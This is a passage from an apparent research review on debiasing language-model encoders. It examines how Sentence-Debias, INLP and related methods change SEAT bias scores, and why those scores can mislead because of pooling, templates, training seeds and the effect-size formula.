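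GPT-2's average score for race fell slightly with Sentence-Debias, from 0.448 to 0.421, but scores on some individual tests changed much more. The score on one version of the "angry black woman" test fell from 1.060 to 0.403. SEAT-3 and SEAT-5 both measure whether European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are, yet the SEAT-3 score rose from 0.431 to 0.922 while the SEAT-5 score fell from 0.696 to 0.281.

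Retraining lowered GPT-2's race score much further, to 0.139 with CDA and 0.162 with dropout. CDA swaps words from the same lists that Sentence-Debias uses, but dropout achieved nearly the same score without a word list, so CDA's result may not mean that the lists are adequate and the projection is at fault. The two methods also raised GPT-2's gender average by almost the same amount, to 0.480 and 0.476. Both methods train the model further on Wikipedia, which may explain the changes better than anything designed to reduce bias.

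### Religion

Ranking the methods by their average religion scores can be misleading. In BERT, only the two tests that compare Christian with Islamic terms are significant before debiasing. Both show Christian terms closer to positive words.

| Test | BERT | Sentence-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion-1: Christian and Islamic terms | 0.744* | 0.728* | 0.473* |
| Religion-1b: Christian and Jewish terms | −0.067 | 0.003 | −0.301 |
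| Religion-2: Christian and Islamic terms | 1.009* | 0.985* | 0.787* |
| Religion-2b: Christian and Jewish terms | −0.147 | 0.038 | −0.280 |
| Average absolute value | 0.492 | 0.439 | 0.460 |

Sentence-Debias has the lower average score, but most of its improvement comes from the two Jewish comparisons, where BERT showed no significant bias before debiasing. It leaves the association against Islamic terms almost unchanged. INLP weakens that association considerably and has a worse average only because it pushes the Jewish comparisons further from zero. INLP is the better choice here for someone concerned about how an encoder represents Muslims.

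Sentence-Debias increased GPT-2's measured bias on two religion tests. The Religion-2 score, already significant at 0.617, rose to 0.900. The score for the corresponding comparison of Christian and Jewish terms rose from 0.286 to 0.421 and became significant.

### Why scores overshoot zero

In BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, the two methods together changed 36 gender scores. Of these, 35 fell, moving away from the stereotype and towards its reverse, and the other rose by 0.002. This is good evidence that both methods find directions related to the stereotype, even allowing for the overlap between tests, because deleting random directions should raise some scores and lower others.

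In BERT, Sentence-Debias lowered every score by between 0.37 and 0.58, whatever its starting value. A drop of that size brings 0.931 much closer to zero, but it makes 0.090 negative, which reverses the association, and moves −0.124 further from zero.

The formula for the effect size may explain why, although this is an inference. Checking it would require the gaps between groups and the standard deviations, but Meade and colleagues published only the effect sizes.

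Projection removes only the part of the gap between the groups that lies along the estimated gender direction. A score near zero may be the sum of a stereotyped contribution along that direction and a reversed one along others. In that case, projection removes the stereotyped contribution and leaves the reversed one.

That remainder may be small, but $d$ divides it by the standard deviation of the associations, which projection can also shrink. For example, some male sentences lie further along the gender direction than others, and projection removes this variation as well as the difference between the groups along that direction. So $d$ can be large even when the remainder is small.

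Suppose the associations with mathematics over arts are 0.055 and −0.005 for two male sentences, and 0.005 and −0.055 for two female sentences. The gap between the group means is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.039, so $d$ is 1.28. After projection, the associations might be 0.005 and −0.015 for the male sentences, and 0.015 and −0.005 for the female ones. The gap is now −0.01, a fifth of its former size, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.011, so $d$ is −0.89. With the old standard deviation, $d$ would have been −0.26.

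On Test 7, the gap may not have changed at all. Shrinking the spread within each group to a little under a fifth of its original value would be enough to turn −0.124 into −0.626. On Test 6b, the gap must have reversed, because the score changed sign. A large negative score after debiasing doesn't establish that the encoder now has a large reversed bias, because the remaining differences in similarity may be very small.

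### Significance tests for the original experiment

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) proposes a method that retrains BERT and compares it with Sentence-Debias. The comparison table includes p-values, which the original Sentence-Debias paper lacks. Its effect sizes for Sentence-Debias are within 0.01 of the original ones but not identical, so the researchers probably ran the method again.

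Five of the six gender tests are significant at the 0.05 level before debiasing, but only Test 8b is afterwards, with an effect size of 0.54 and a p-value of 0.002. Yarrabelly and colleagues nevertheless describe the Sentence-Debias results as not significant, and argue that these results therefore can't prove a reduction in bias.

The argument is based on a misreading of the p-value, which concerns whether an association is present, not whether a method has reduced it. After successful debiasing, the scores should not be significant. Showing a reduction would require testing the difference between the scores before and after debiasing.

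The result on Test 6b is more damaging to Sentence-Debias. BERT's original effect size was 0.108, which was not significant. After debiasing it was −0.434, with a p-value of 0.997, so a test in the opposite direction would have a p-value of about 0.003. By that standard, Sentence-Debias gave BERT a significant association of women with career and men with family.

The Sentence-Debias results warrant some caution because the table has errors elsewhere. In the column for the paper's own method, an effect size of 0.72 has a p-value of 0.63, although a positive effect should have a one-sided p-value below about 0.5. The p-values for Sentence-Debias are consistent with their effect sizes.

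### Conceptors and FairFil

The survey did not test conceptors or FairFil, so the scores for these methods come from the teams that developed them. Yifei and colleagues report that conceptors lower BERT's average gender score from 0.620 to 0.311, which is lower than the Sentence-Debias score but higher than the INLP score. CI-BERT, the version that retrains the model, reaches 0.280. Conceptors also lower all six signed scores, which again moves Test 7 further from zero, from −0.124 to −0.292.

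The 0.311 average is probably too low, because the team tried different texts, word lists and thresholds for discarding outlying words, then reported the combination with the best SEAT scores. Without discarding, the averages range from 0.358 to 0.612 depending on the text and word list, and the highest is hardly an improvement on unmodified BERT. A fairer estimate is 0.358, from the default settings the team used for models they did not tune.

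With those default settings, the results for larger models are modest:

| Model | Before | With conceptors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 0.332 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2, large version | 0.812 | 0.639 |
| GPT-J | 0.940 | 0.833 |

GPT-J, a text-generating model with six billion parameters, has five significant gender scores before debiasing, and all five remain significant afterward. Racial bias is again harder to reduce than gender bias. A conceptor built from eight words, including "african", "asian" and "europe", lowers BERT's average race score only from 0.620 to 0.577.

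Yifei and colleagues also ran five intersectional tests, which compare groups defined by both race and gender. Combining the race and gender conceptors with AND lowered BERT's average on these tests from 0.673 to 0.434, a bigger drop than with either conceptor alone. The combined conceptor had little effect on the ordinary tests, where the averages were still 0.591 for gender and 0.604 for race.

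FairFil's average gender score on BERT is 0.150, well below the 0.256 that Liang and colleagues reported for Sentence-Debias from the same starting point.

### Do later papers rerun Sentence-Debias and INLP?

New debiasing papers often list Sentence-Debias and INLP as baselines but do not always rerun the tests, so more teams may appear to have tested these methods than actually have. Yifei and colleagues state that they took their baseline results from the earlier survey, while other papers are less clear about where theirs came from.

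Lan, Wang and colleagues (August 2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, presented a method that fine-tunes a model until its predictions agree across prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Their SEAT table includes both baselines, and they state in the appendix that they ran the baselines with default settings. Yet their gender scores for INLP, CDA and dropout (0.204, 0.722 and 0.765) match Meade and colleagues' to three decimal places. CDA and dropout both involve random choices during training, so a new run would be very unlikely to match that closely. They also give INLP a StereoSet score of 67.25 where the survey has 57.25, which looks like a copying error.

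The race scores in that table differ from the survey's and are harder to explain. Unmodified BERT scores 0.716 in the table but 0.620 in the survey, while Sentence-Debias scores almost the same in both (0.610 and 0.612). The table therefore shows Sentence-Debias reducing racial bias by 0.106. If the table's two scores come from different experiments, most of that reduction may be an artefact of combining them.

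*Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test either method on SEAT. Its scores for the "original" model match Liang and colleagues' scores for unmodified BERT, rounded to two decimal places. Sentence-Debias appears only in a StereoSet comparison labelled as Llama 3, where its figures are the ones the survey reported for GPT-2. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes both methods but compares its own SEAT scores only with those of newer methods that train the encoder further.

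These later tables therefore add little independent evidence. The distinct gender scores for Sentence-Debias come from Liang and colleagues, Meade and colleagues, and probably Yarrabelly and colleagues, who repeated the original set-up. The survey is the only clear source for INLP.

### The pattern across studies

Sentence-Debias lowers BERT's average gender score by 28% by Liang and colleagues' figures in the original paper, and by 30% by Meade and colleagues' in the survey, despite different word lists, text and pooling. INLP lowers it by 67%. The reductions differ on other encoders. Sentence-Debias lowers the average by 43% on ALBERT and 10% on RoBERTa, and INLP lowers it by 45% and 12%.

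Projection moves gender scores away from the stereotype in all three encoders, though by varying amounts. This lowers the average when the scores start well above zero but can raise it when they start near zero. Race and religion scores show no comparable pattern, so a good result on gender is a poor guide to how the same method will perform on another kind of bias.

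## How far can a change in a SEAT score be trusted?

A drop in a SEAT score after debiasing is good evidence that the method changed how the encoder represents the sentences in that test, but much weaker evidence of how much bias the method removed. Ordinary choices in running the test can change the score as much as debiasing does.

Published scores for BERT without any debiasing show how large this effect can be. The table lists four scores on SEAT-6, which compares male and female names with career and family. The highest comes from Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, who reran several bias tests to find out why published results disagree. ("Cased" versions of BERT distinguish capital letters from small ones.)

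| Team | BERT version | Sentence vector | SEAT-6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | Larger, cased | [CLS] | 0.08 |
| Liang and colleagues | Smaller | [CLS] after one additional layer | 0.477 |
| Meade and colleagues | Smaller | Average of token vectors | 0.931 |
| Husse and Spitz | Smaller, cased | [CLS] | 1.05 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.97. On the same test, Sentence-Debias lowered BERT's score by 0.57 in Liang and colleagues' experiment and by 0.58 in Meade and colleagues', and INLP lowered it by 0.61. Taking the "before" score from the last row and the "after" score from the first would therefore show a bigger improvement than either method achieved, without any debiasing. This may have happened with the race scores in Lan and colleagues' comparison table, where the baseline and debiased scores seem to come from different experiments.

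### Where the spread comes from

Husse and Spitz varied the set-up of the test while keeping the encoder the same. Besides templates, they used comments from Reddit that contained the test's words. Besides the [CLS] vector, they used the vector of the name or concept word itself, as it appears in the sentence. For the smaller BERT, the gender and career scores were:

| Groups represented by | Sentences | Vector | Score |
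|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Templates | [CLS] | 1.05 |
| Names | Reddit comments | [CLS] | 0.58 |
| Names | Templates | The word's own | 0.47 |
| Names | Reddit comments | The word's own | 0.63 |
| Group terms | Templates | [CLS] | 0.18 |

Switching from the [CLS] vector to the word's own vector lowers the score by 0.58, as much as Sentence-Debias did in Meade and colleagues' experiment. Switching from templates to Reddit comments lowers it by 0.47. The two effects aren't additive, because Reddit comments lower the score for [CLS] vectors but raise it for the word's own vector. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct a published score for its pooling or its sentences.

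The choice of vector can even reverse a result. On a test that compares the names of European American men and African American women with traits stereotypical of each group, BERT scored −0.53 with [CLS] vectors and 1.49 with word vectors. Across all eight tests that Husse and Spitz ran, the correlation between BERT's scores from the two kinds of vector was −0.44. Eight tests are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they provide no evidence that the two versions of SEAT rank the strength of BERT's stereotypes similarly.

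The version of the model also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. In their table of earlier results, Husse and Spitz list May and colleagues' score for BERT on this test as −0.34, but the original paper reported 0.08. Husse and Spitz used the smaller cased version of BERT and thank Chandler May for supplying the full results, so −0.34 is apparently that version's score. If so, model size accounted for a difference of about 0.4 in May and colleagues' experiment.

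It would also mean that two teams got −0.34 and 1.05 from the same version of BERT with the same pooling. That difference of 1.39 is more than twice the largest effect of debiasing on this test. Husse and Spitz describe their differences from the earlier BERT results as slight, and suggest that cleaned-up templates and variations in the model explain them. Pooling may well explain much of the gap between Liang and colleagues' 0.477 and Meade and colleagues' 0.931, but the known differences in set-up don't fully account for the spread in the first table.

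### Inconsistent p-values and a coding error

May and colleagues noticed signs of trouble when they introduced SEAT. SEAT-7 (mathematics and arts) and SEAT-8 (science and arts) overlap heavily and have word lists of the same size, so an encoder that has learned one stereotype should show the other about as clearly. The simplest encoder, CBoW, behaved as expected, but three others did not:

| Encoder | p-value on SEAT-7 (mathematics) | p-value on SEAT-8 (science) |
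|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| BERT | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

BERT's result for mathematics has the lowest p-value the code can report, while its result for science is not significant. GPT shows the opposite pattern.

SEAT-3, 4 and 5 test the same racial stereotype with progressively shorter word lists. Shorter lists make an association harder to detect, so the p-value should rise from one test to the next. ELMo's p-values fell instead, from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that ELMo gives very different vectors to words with similar meanings. If so, a list of names or pleasant words doesn't form a coherent group in ELMo's embeddings, and results for one list may not hold for another.

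Husse and Spitz later found a coding error that offers a simpler explanation for ELMo's low scores. The function that computes ELMo's vectors takes a list of words, but the SEAT code gave it the whole sentence as a single string, so it treated every character as a word. "This is Adam." became "T", "h", "i", "s" and so on. Correcting the error raised ELMo's score from 0.42 to 1.18 for flowers and insects, from −0.38 to 0.37 on SEAT-3, and from −0.38 to 1.38 on SEAT-6. With the corrected SEAT-6 score, ELMo would have ranked fourth of the seven encoders in the original comparison instead of last. ELMo's case supports May and colleagues' warning against treating a low score as evidence that an encoder is unbiased.

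The error may explain ELMo's falling p-values on the race tests and its failure to associate single flower names with pleasant words. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because Husse and Spitz did not rerun SEAT-4, SEAT-5 or the tests on isolated words. The error affects only ELMo, so it can't explain the contradictory results for BERT, GenSen and GPT.

Tan and Celis reused the code, including the error, in a 2019 paper that introduced the version of SEAT with word vectors. Their ELMo score for flowers and insects rose from 0.01 to 1.24 when Husse and Spitz reran the test. Liang and colleagues also tested ELMo, so it is worth checking how the code passed sentences to the encoder before relying on those results.

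### Do different templates agree?

SEAT averages over several templates on the assumption that they all add little meaning to the inserted word. To test this, Delobelle and colleagues compiled lists of professions stereotyped as female and as male, and drew 20 random subsets of ten professions from each. They measured the gender bias of every subset with each of eleven templates. Some subsets should be more stereotyped than others by chance, and templates that measure the same bias should identify the same ones.

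With [CLS] vectors, scores from different templates often disagreed. Correlations were weak and sometimes negative even among the nine of eleven templates that were meant to be bland. "There is the [word]." and "The [word] is there." contain the same words, but their scores had a slight negative correlation.

Much of the disagreement between templates seems to come from the [CLS] vector, which represents the template as well as the word. The same subsets and templates gave steadier correlations when the experiment used the word's own vector. Even good templates would agree poorly if random subsets of the same list barely differed in bias, but the steadier correlations largely rule out this explanation, since the subsets must differ enough for a more stable measurement to rank them.

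Delobelle and colleagues also checked how bland the templates were. They left the slot empty and compared BERT's probabilities for gendered words in each template with those in "This is the [word]." The relative entropy, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, ranged from 0.05 to 0.22 for SEAT's other seven templates and was 1.49 for "The [word] is an engineer." SEAT's templates are fairly bland by this measure, but they still produced conflicting rankings. A template can therefore change a SEAT score substantially even when it has little effect on BERT's probabilities for gendered words.

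The team then compared six ways of getting a vector for a word. Two used the [CLS] vector, one with a template and one without, and the other four used some form of the word's own vector. Scores from the two [CLS] methods correlated weakly with each other and with scores from the other four. This weak correlation is a particular concern for the results of Liang and colleagues, who used a [CLS] vector passed through one more layer. Meade and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence. The comparison did not include that method, so it is unclear how steady their scores would be across templates.

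The choice of words in the lists can also strongly affect how much bias a test measures, as Antoniak and Mimno showed in 2021. For that reason, Delobelle and colleagues did not study the word lists.

### Do different training runs agree?

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, tested whether SEAT gives the same result for two copies of BERT trained in the same way. They trained five copies of the smaller version and five of the larger from scratch, varying only the random seed within each size. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

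On many SEAT tests, some of these copies scored above zero and others below, and some had a significant association where others had none. Two teams that trained BERT with identical settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same stereotype. The copies were almost equally good at ordinary tasks. For example, the smaller ones averaged 91.2% accuracy at classifying film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

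Aribandi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT is trained to make good predictions, with no direct constraint on the angles between sentence vectors. Different runs can therefore predict equally well with different angles. They also used a clustering algorithm to check whether SEAT's sets of sentences, such as the pleasant and unpleasant ones, formed separate groups. Often they didn't, and the result varied between runs. If the vectors of pleasant sentences don't lie near one another, an average similarity to them means little.

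Comparing one copy of BERT before and after projection is still fair, because both versions come from the same seed. But the comparison can't establish that the method would work as well on another copy. In Meade and colleagues' experiments, Sentence-Debias lowered all six of BERT's gender scores, which was an improvement only where a score started well above zero. If another copy started with lower scores, the same decrease could move them further from zero and so increase the measured bias.

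Methods that continue training the model, such as CDA and dropout, also introduce random choices, so part of the change in their scores could come from the seed. That part is probably smaller than the differences Aribandi and colleagues found, since they trained each copy of the model from scratch.

### Can the effect size rank amounts of bias?

Even if researchers agreed on the model, templates and pooling, the effect size $d$ might be the wrong quantity for comparing amounts of bias. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, set out two requirements for a bias score. Its highest and lowest possible values should not depend on how a model represents the group words, and it should be zero only if every tested word is equally close to both groups. They prove that $d$ meets the first but not the second.

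The proof relies on biases cancelling out. Suppose "engineer" and "secretary" are both closer to "he" than to "she", by the same amount. Both words are biased, but SEAT only measures the difference between their biases, so they contribute nothing to the score. If the other words in the test cancel out in the same way, $d$ is zero. A debiasing method could get a perfect score while leaving every profession closer to "he" than to "she".

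If a debiasing method worked perfectly and made every association exactly equal, the numerator and the standard deviation would both be zero, and $d$ would be undefined. A method that came close could have almost any score, since $d$ doesn't depend on the overall size of the associations.

In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, an earlier paper from the same group, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) give an example of $d$ ranking biases in the wrong order. They used BERT to compare "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist", and got an effect size of 1.73. They then replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse". Both new words had stronger gender associations, so the score should have risen. They report that it fell to almost zero.

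The published figures can't be right as described, because $d$ can't be lower than 1 with two words per group and no overlap between the groups. The argument is still sound, as a version with invented numbers shows. Each number is how much more strongly a word is associated with male terms than with female terms.

| | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Gap between means | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
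| Milder jobs | 0.02, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.02 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| One job in each group replaced | 0.02, 0.10 | −0.02, −0.10 | 0.12 | 1.66 |

After the replacement, every job is at least as biased as the one it replaced, and the gap between the groups is three times as large. But $d$ has fallen because the new jobs increased the variation within each group.

The effect can be much stronger in a longer test. If there are $n$ sentences in each group, and no sentence in the first group has a lower association than any in the second, the smallest possible effect size is

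$$d_{\min}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2n-1}}$$

With 64 sentences for each gender, the SEAT-6 score can be as low as 0.18 even when practically every male sentence is closer to career than every female one. This would take an extreme arrangement, with one sentence's association far from the rest and the others nearly equal, but it shows that a low score doesn't rule out a consistent gender difference.

Schröder and colleagues (2024) compared two selections of job titles in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The associations of the male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs were clearly separate in the smaller selection and overlapped slightly in the larger one, yet the smaller selection had the lower effect size.

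Schröder and colleagues found that the effect size was correctly low in GPT, where the associations of the two groups of jobs largely overlapped. They accept that a large difference between two effect sizes probably reflects a real difference in bias, and they consider the test suitable for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size. By that standard, INLP's large reduction of BERT's average gender score is probably meaningful, but the change of 0.012 in ELMo's average after Sentence-Debias is not.

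### An alternative score

As a replacement, the 2021 paper by Schröder and colleagues proposes SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings). Let $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ be the average vectors of the male and female words, after rescaling each word's vector to length 1. For a set $W$ of words that should be neutral,

$$\mathrm{SAME}(W)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\bigl|\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)\bigr|$$

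SAME averages how far each word leans towards either gender, regardless of which one. All the values are positive, so biases can't cancel out. In the invented example, SAME would triple when the more biased jobs were added, as the gap did.

To test bias scores, Schröder and colleagues created models whose bias they knew. They fine-tuned BERT 330 times on sentences about 258 occupations, controlling how often each occupation appeared with male or female pronouns. They then compared each occupation's score with its proportion of male pronouns in the training text. For SAME, the average $R^2$ was about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it varied widely between models. For MAC, the score that Liang and colleagues used for religion, it was close to 0. Schröder and colleagues advise against using MAC at all.

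SEAT's association score for a single word did exactly as well as SAME, because the two differ only by a constant factor within one model. So $d$ is weak because of how it combines the word scores, not because it uses cosine similarity to compute each one.

SAME has a drawback for evaluating debiasing because cosine similarity ignores the length of $\hat a-\hat b$. If a method made the male and female vectors almost identical, shrinking this difference a hundredfold but keeping its direction, the SAME score would not change, even though no word would be noticeably closer to one gender than to the other. Researchers could avoid much of the ambiguity in a change in $d$ by also publishing the gap between the group means and the standard deviation, so that readers could see which had changed.

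In the 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues also calculated a gender direction in the smaller BERT from each of 25 word pairs, and found that these directions had little in common. When they combined all the pairs with PCA, the first component mostly reflected two unusual pairs. Leaving those two out gave a component that represented the others better. Sentence-Debias also uses PCA, but on thousands of sentences, which may make it less sensitive to a single pair. Still, a small change to its word list could change the direction it removes, and therefore the SEAT score.

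### Scores before and after fine-tuning

SEAT scores are harder to compare when the encoder's weights have changed. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues argue in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (September 2026) that fine-tuning reshapes the whole embedding space, so a change in a SEAT score may reflect "geometric artefacts" rather than a change in bias.

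Their alternative describes each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. These similarities can be compared between two versions of a model, even if the versions place the sentence in different parts of the embedding space. The method then measures whether fine-tuning has moved sentences about a social group towards positive or negative sentences.

Researchers fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma language models on harmful and harmless text, then blended the resulting models to get different degrees of bias. For all three model families, their method was better than a SEAT-based score at detecting which models had become more biased on two of three benchmarks. Their method worked least well on Gemma.

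The theoretical argument is weaker than the experimental result. SEAT only compares vectors from the same model, so rotating the whole space would leave every score unchanged. To change a score, fine-tuning would have to distort the space, for example by pushing all the vectors closer together. The SEAT-based score in the experiment was also more sensitive to such distortions than $d$, because it didn't divide by a standard deviation.

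The concern applies most directly to Liang and colleagues' comparisons between versions of BERT. For example, some of the drop in the average gender score after fine-tuning on CoLA may have nothing to do with gender. The concern also applies to CDA and dropout, because they too change the encoder's weights. Projection doesn't change the weights, but it does change the angles between vectors, so it could cause a milder form of the problem.

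### The case for SEAT

Husse and Spitz found that three methods of measuring bias agreed more closely than the original papers suggested. They compared SEAT, the version of SEAT that uses word vectors, and the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which combines many effect sizes calculated from randomly chosen Reddit comments. For ELMo, the original gender and career scores were −0.38, −0.10 and 1.31, respectively. With the coding error corrected, they were 1.38, 1.41 and 1.43. Across all eight tests, the correlations between the three methods on ELMo were between 0.79 and 0.86.

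The agreement doesn't extend to BERT, the encoder used in most debiasing experiments. For BERT, the same three methods gave 1.05, 0.47 and 0.35 for gender and career, and SEAT's correlation with CEAT across the eight tests was only 0.02. One of BERT's CEAT scores also fell from 0.98 in the original paper to 0.54 in the rerun, a larger change than Husse and Spitz suggest when they call the differences marginal.

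They also found cosine-based tests more robust than the one alternative they tried, which uses the probabilities that BERT assigns to words. The alternative's score for flowers and insects was 0.41 with a short word list and 0.09 with the full one. With rare words, the probabilities were sometimes too small for the computer to represent, and the test returned no score. They acknowledge that a single method is not enough to judge all probability-based tests.

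For measuring gender bias, Husse and Spitz recommend group terms instead of names, because names also suggest ethnicity and age. This casts doubt on Sentence-Debias's improvement on BERT in Meade and colleagues' experiments, which came entirely from the tests that use names. Husse and Spitz also recommend the word's own vector instead of a sentence vector. That is a problem for anyone who wants to debias sentence embeddings, because a search engine or classifier would use the sentence vector.

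The direction of a change is more trustworthy than its size. In Meade and colleagues' experiments, projection lowered 35 of 36 gender scores, which would be unlikely if SEAT's results were mostly noise. The sizes are less consistent between experiments. Sentence-Debias lowered BERT's SEAT-6 score by almost the same amount in Liang and colleagues' experiment as in Meade and colleagues', despite the different pooling. But it lowered the SEAT-7 score by 0.06 in Liang and colleagues' experiment and by 0.50 in Meade and colleagues'.

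## Does debiasing carry over to other words, sentences and benchmarks?

Gender debiasing mostly carries over. Projecting out a gender direction estimated from ordinary text lowers BERT's scores on SEAT's artificial sentences, and it also works on first names that weren't used to estimate the direction. It usually reduces gender stereotypes on two other benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, as well. For race and religion, an improvement on SEAT doesn't reliably predict the results on those two benchmarks.

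### From ordinary text to SEAT's sentences

Sentence-Debias estimates its gender direction from Wikipedia articles, film reviews and similar text, while SEAT uses sentences like "This is John." To see how much the source of the sentences matters, Liang and colleagues also fitted the method on templates such as "This is ___." and "I am a ___.", which closely resemble SEAT's sentences. They compared both versions with averages of debiased word vectors. The scores are averages over the six gender tests.

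| Sentence vector | Debiasing | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.354 |
| BERT | Sentence-Debias, simple templates | 0.298 |
| BERT | Sentence-Debias, ordinary text | 0.256 |
| Average of FastText word vectors | Word by word | 0.565 |
| Average of BERT word vectors | Word by word | 0.861 |

Ordinary text lowers BERT's score by 28%, while the simple templates lower it by 16%, even though the templates match the test. This suggests that the direction found in ordinary text also captures gender in SEAT's sentences. However, the two versions differ by only 0.042, with no margin of error given. The ordinary sentences probably also far outnumbered the templates, so their quantity may explain the difference as well as their variety does.

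Liang and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that debiasing individual words is not enough. That evidence is weak because both the sentence vector and the debiasing method change in these rows, and the table doesn't give a score for either averaged vector before debiasing. FastText is also a different, older model with a fixed vector for each word. For BERT, averaging alone may account for much of the high score, since unmodified BERT scored 0.620 on average when Meade and colleagues used the mean of its token vectors.

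Projecting a direction out of every word vector and then averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging first and projecting afterwards. The word-level method must therefore have done worse because it used a different direction or because it treated some words differently, as Hard-Debias does by leaving gender in "man" and "woman".

### More sentences and more sources

Liang and colleagues ran two further experiments on fine-tuned versions of BERT. In the first, they divided 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts and fitted Sentence-Debias on every combination of the parts. For BERT fine-tuned on film reviews (SST-2), the average SEAT score fell as they added sentences. For BERT fine-tuned on question answering (QNLI), it fell at first but soon levelled off.

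The second experiment always used 1,080 sentences, taken from one, two, three or four sources: Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and spoken video reviews. More sources tended to give lower scores. In both experiments, the QNLI results also varied less when the text was larger or more diverse. BERT fine-tuned on grammar judgements (CoLA) showed similar patterns.

The design exaggerates the gain in stability because results from overlapping sets of sentences are bound to be more alike. Two different single parts have no sentences in common, but any two combinations of four parts share at least three parts, and there is only one way to use all five. The comparison of sources has the same problem, since there is only one way to choose all four.

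Each comparison keeps the encoder and the test the same and changes only the sentences used to estimate the bias direction. The experiments therefore support using plenty of varied text for that estimate, but they don't show that the debiased encoder would also score better on sentences unlike SEAT's.

A study of Spanish and French suggests that ordinary text isn't always better than templates for estimating a gender direction. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) estimated the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns for objects, such as *sol* (sun) and *luna* (moon), once from fixed templates and once from Wikipedia sentences. They then measured how much of the difference between the two classes disappeared after projection.

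Templates removed slightly more of the difference in all six combinations of language and model, by 0.007 to 0.016 on a scale where 1 is complete removal. When Xiao and Li also took into account how well the projection preserved the gender of occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz*, templates had the better overall score in only three of the six. These results don't contradict those of Liang and colleagues, because grammatical gender is a rule of the language and not a stereotype. Templates may be enough for a signal that depends almost entirely on the noun.

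### Different words

Several of the words that Sentence-Debias uses to find the gender direction also appear in SEAT, which could make the method look better than it is. Yifei and colleagues provide a check with conceptors, which shrink directions instead of deleting them. They fitted conceptors on three word lists in three text collections and ran the six gender tests each time. One list has 22 group terms from the word-level versions of Tests 7 and 8, including 14 of the 20 words that Liang and colleagues used. Unmodified BERT scores 0.620.

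| Words used for fitting | Brown corpus (mixed, formal) | Film reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests' own 22 group terms | 0.464 | 0.488 | 0.580 |
| Extended list of 388 gendered words | 0.386 | 0.387 | 0.507 |
| 7,578 first names | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.612 |

Fitting on the terms used in the tests gives no advantage, since the extended list does better in all three collections. Even the list of first names does better in the Brown corpus.

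With the 22 group terms and the Brown corpus, the average on the three tests that use first names falls from 0.909 to 0.527, but the average on the three tests that use group terms rises from 0.332 to 0.402. The score for group terms with science and arts stays at 0.783, even though the conceptor was fitted on those group terms.

Sentence-Debias behaved similarly in Meade and colleagues' experiments. The word list had no first names, but the whole improvement came from the tests that use first names. Words shared between the list and the tests therefore probably don't explain much of the measured reduction in gender bias. This is also fairly good evidence that removing a gender direction affects words that were not used to find it.

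The choice of text matters at least as much as the choice of words. Debiasing with the list of first names cuts BERT's score by more than a third with the Brown corpus but hardly at all with Reddit. Yifei and colleagues suggest this is because the Reddit comments are the least similar in style to SEAT's sentences. Another possible reason is that many of the 7,578 names seldom or never occur in discussions of politics, electronics and relationships. If style is the reason, debiasing carries over less easily between kinds of text than Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest.

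### From English to Chinese

Multilingual encoders process many languages with the same weights, so a gender direction found in English might also represent gender in another language. Sheng Liang and colleagues tested this with their method, DensRay, on a multilingual version of BERT. They estimated the gender direction from English words and measured how removing it affected the model's predictions for the blank in sentences like "___ is an administrator", in English and in Chinese translation.

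Their score is the average gap between the log probabilities of "he" and "she", regardless of which is higher:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl|\log p(\text{he}\mid t)-\log p(\text{she}\mid t)\bigr|$$

where $T$ is the set of sentences, one for each occupation. A gap of zero means that the two pronouns are equally likely in every sentence.

| Model and language | Gap before | Gap after | Probability of "he" or "she" before | After |
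|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT, English | 1.98 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | 1.66 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 1.39 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The English direction reduces the gap in Chinese by only 12%. In a typical Chinese sentence, the more likely pronoun was about 4.0 times as probable as the other before debiasing and 3.4 times as probable afterwards. The combined probability of the two pronouns also fell by almost half, so the model became worse at predicting that a pronoun belongs there.

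The change of language is only part of the problem, because DensRay was also much less effective on English in the multilingual model (a 20% reduction) than in the English-only one (82%). Sheng Liang and colleagues did not run SEAT in Chinese, so their result concerns word predictions, not sentence embeddings, and is weak support for transfer between languages.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

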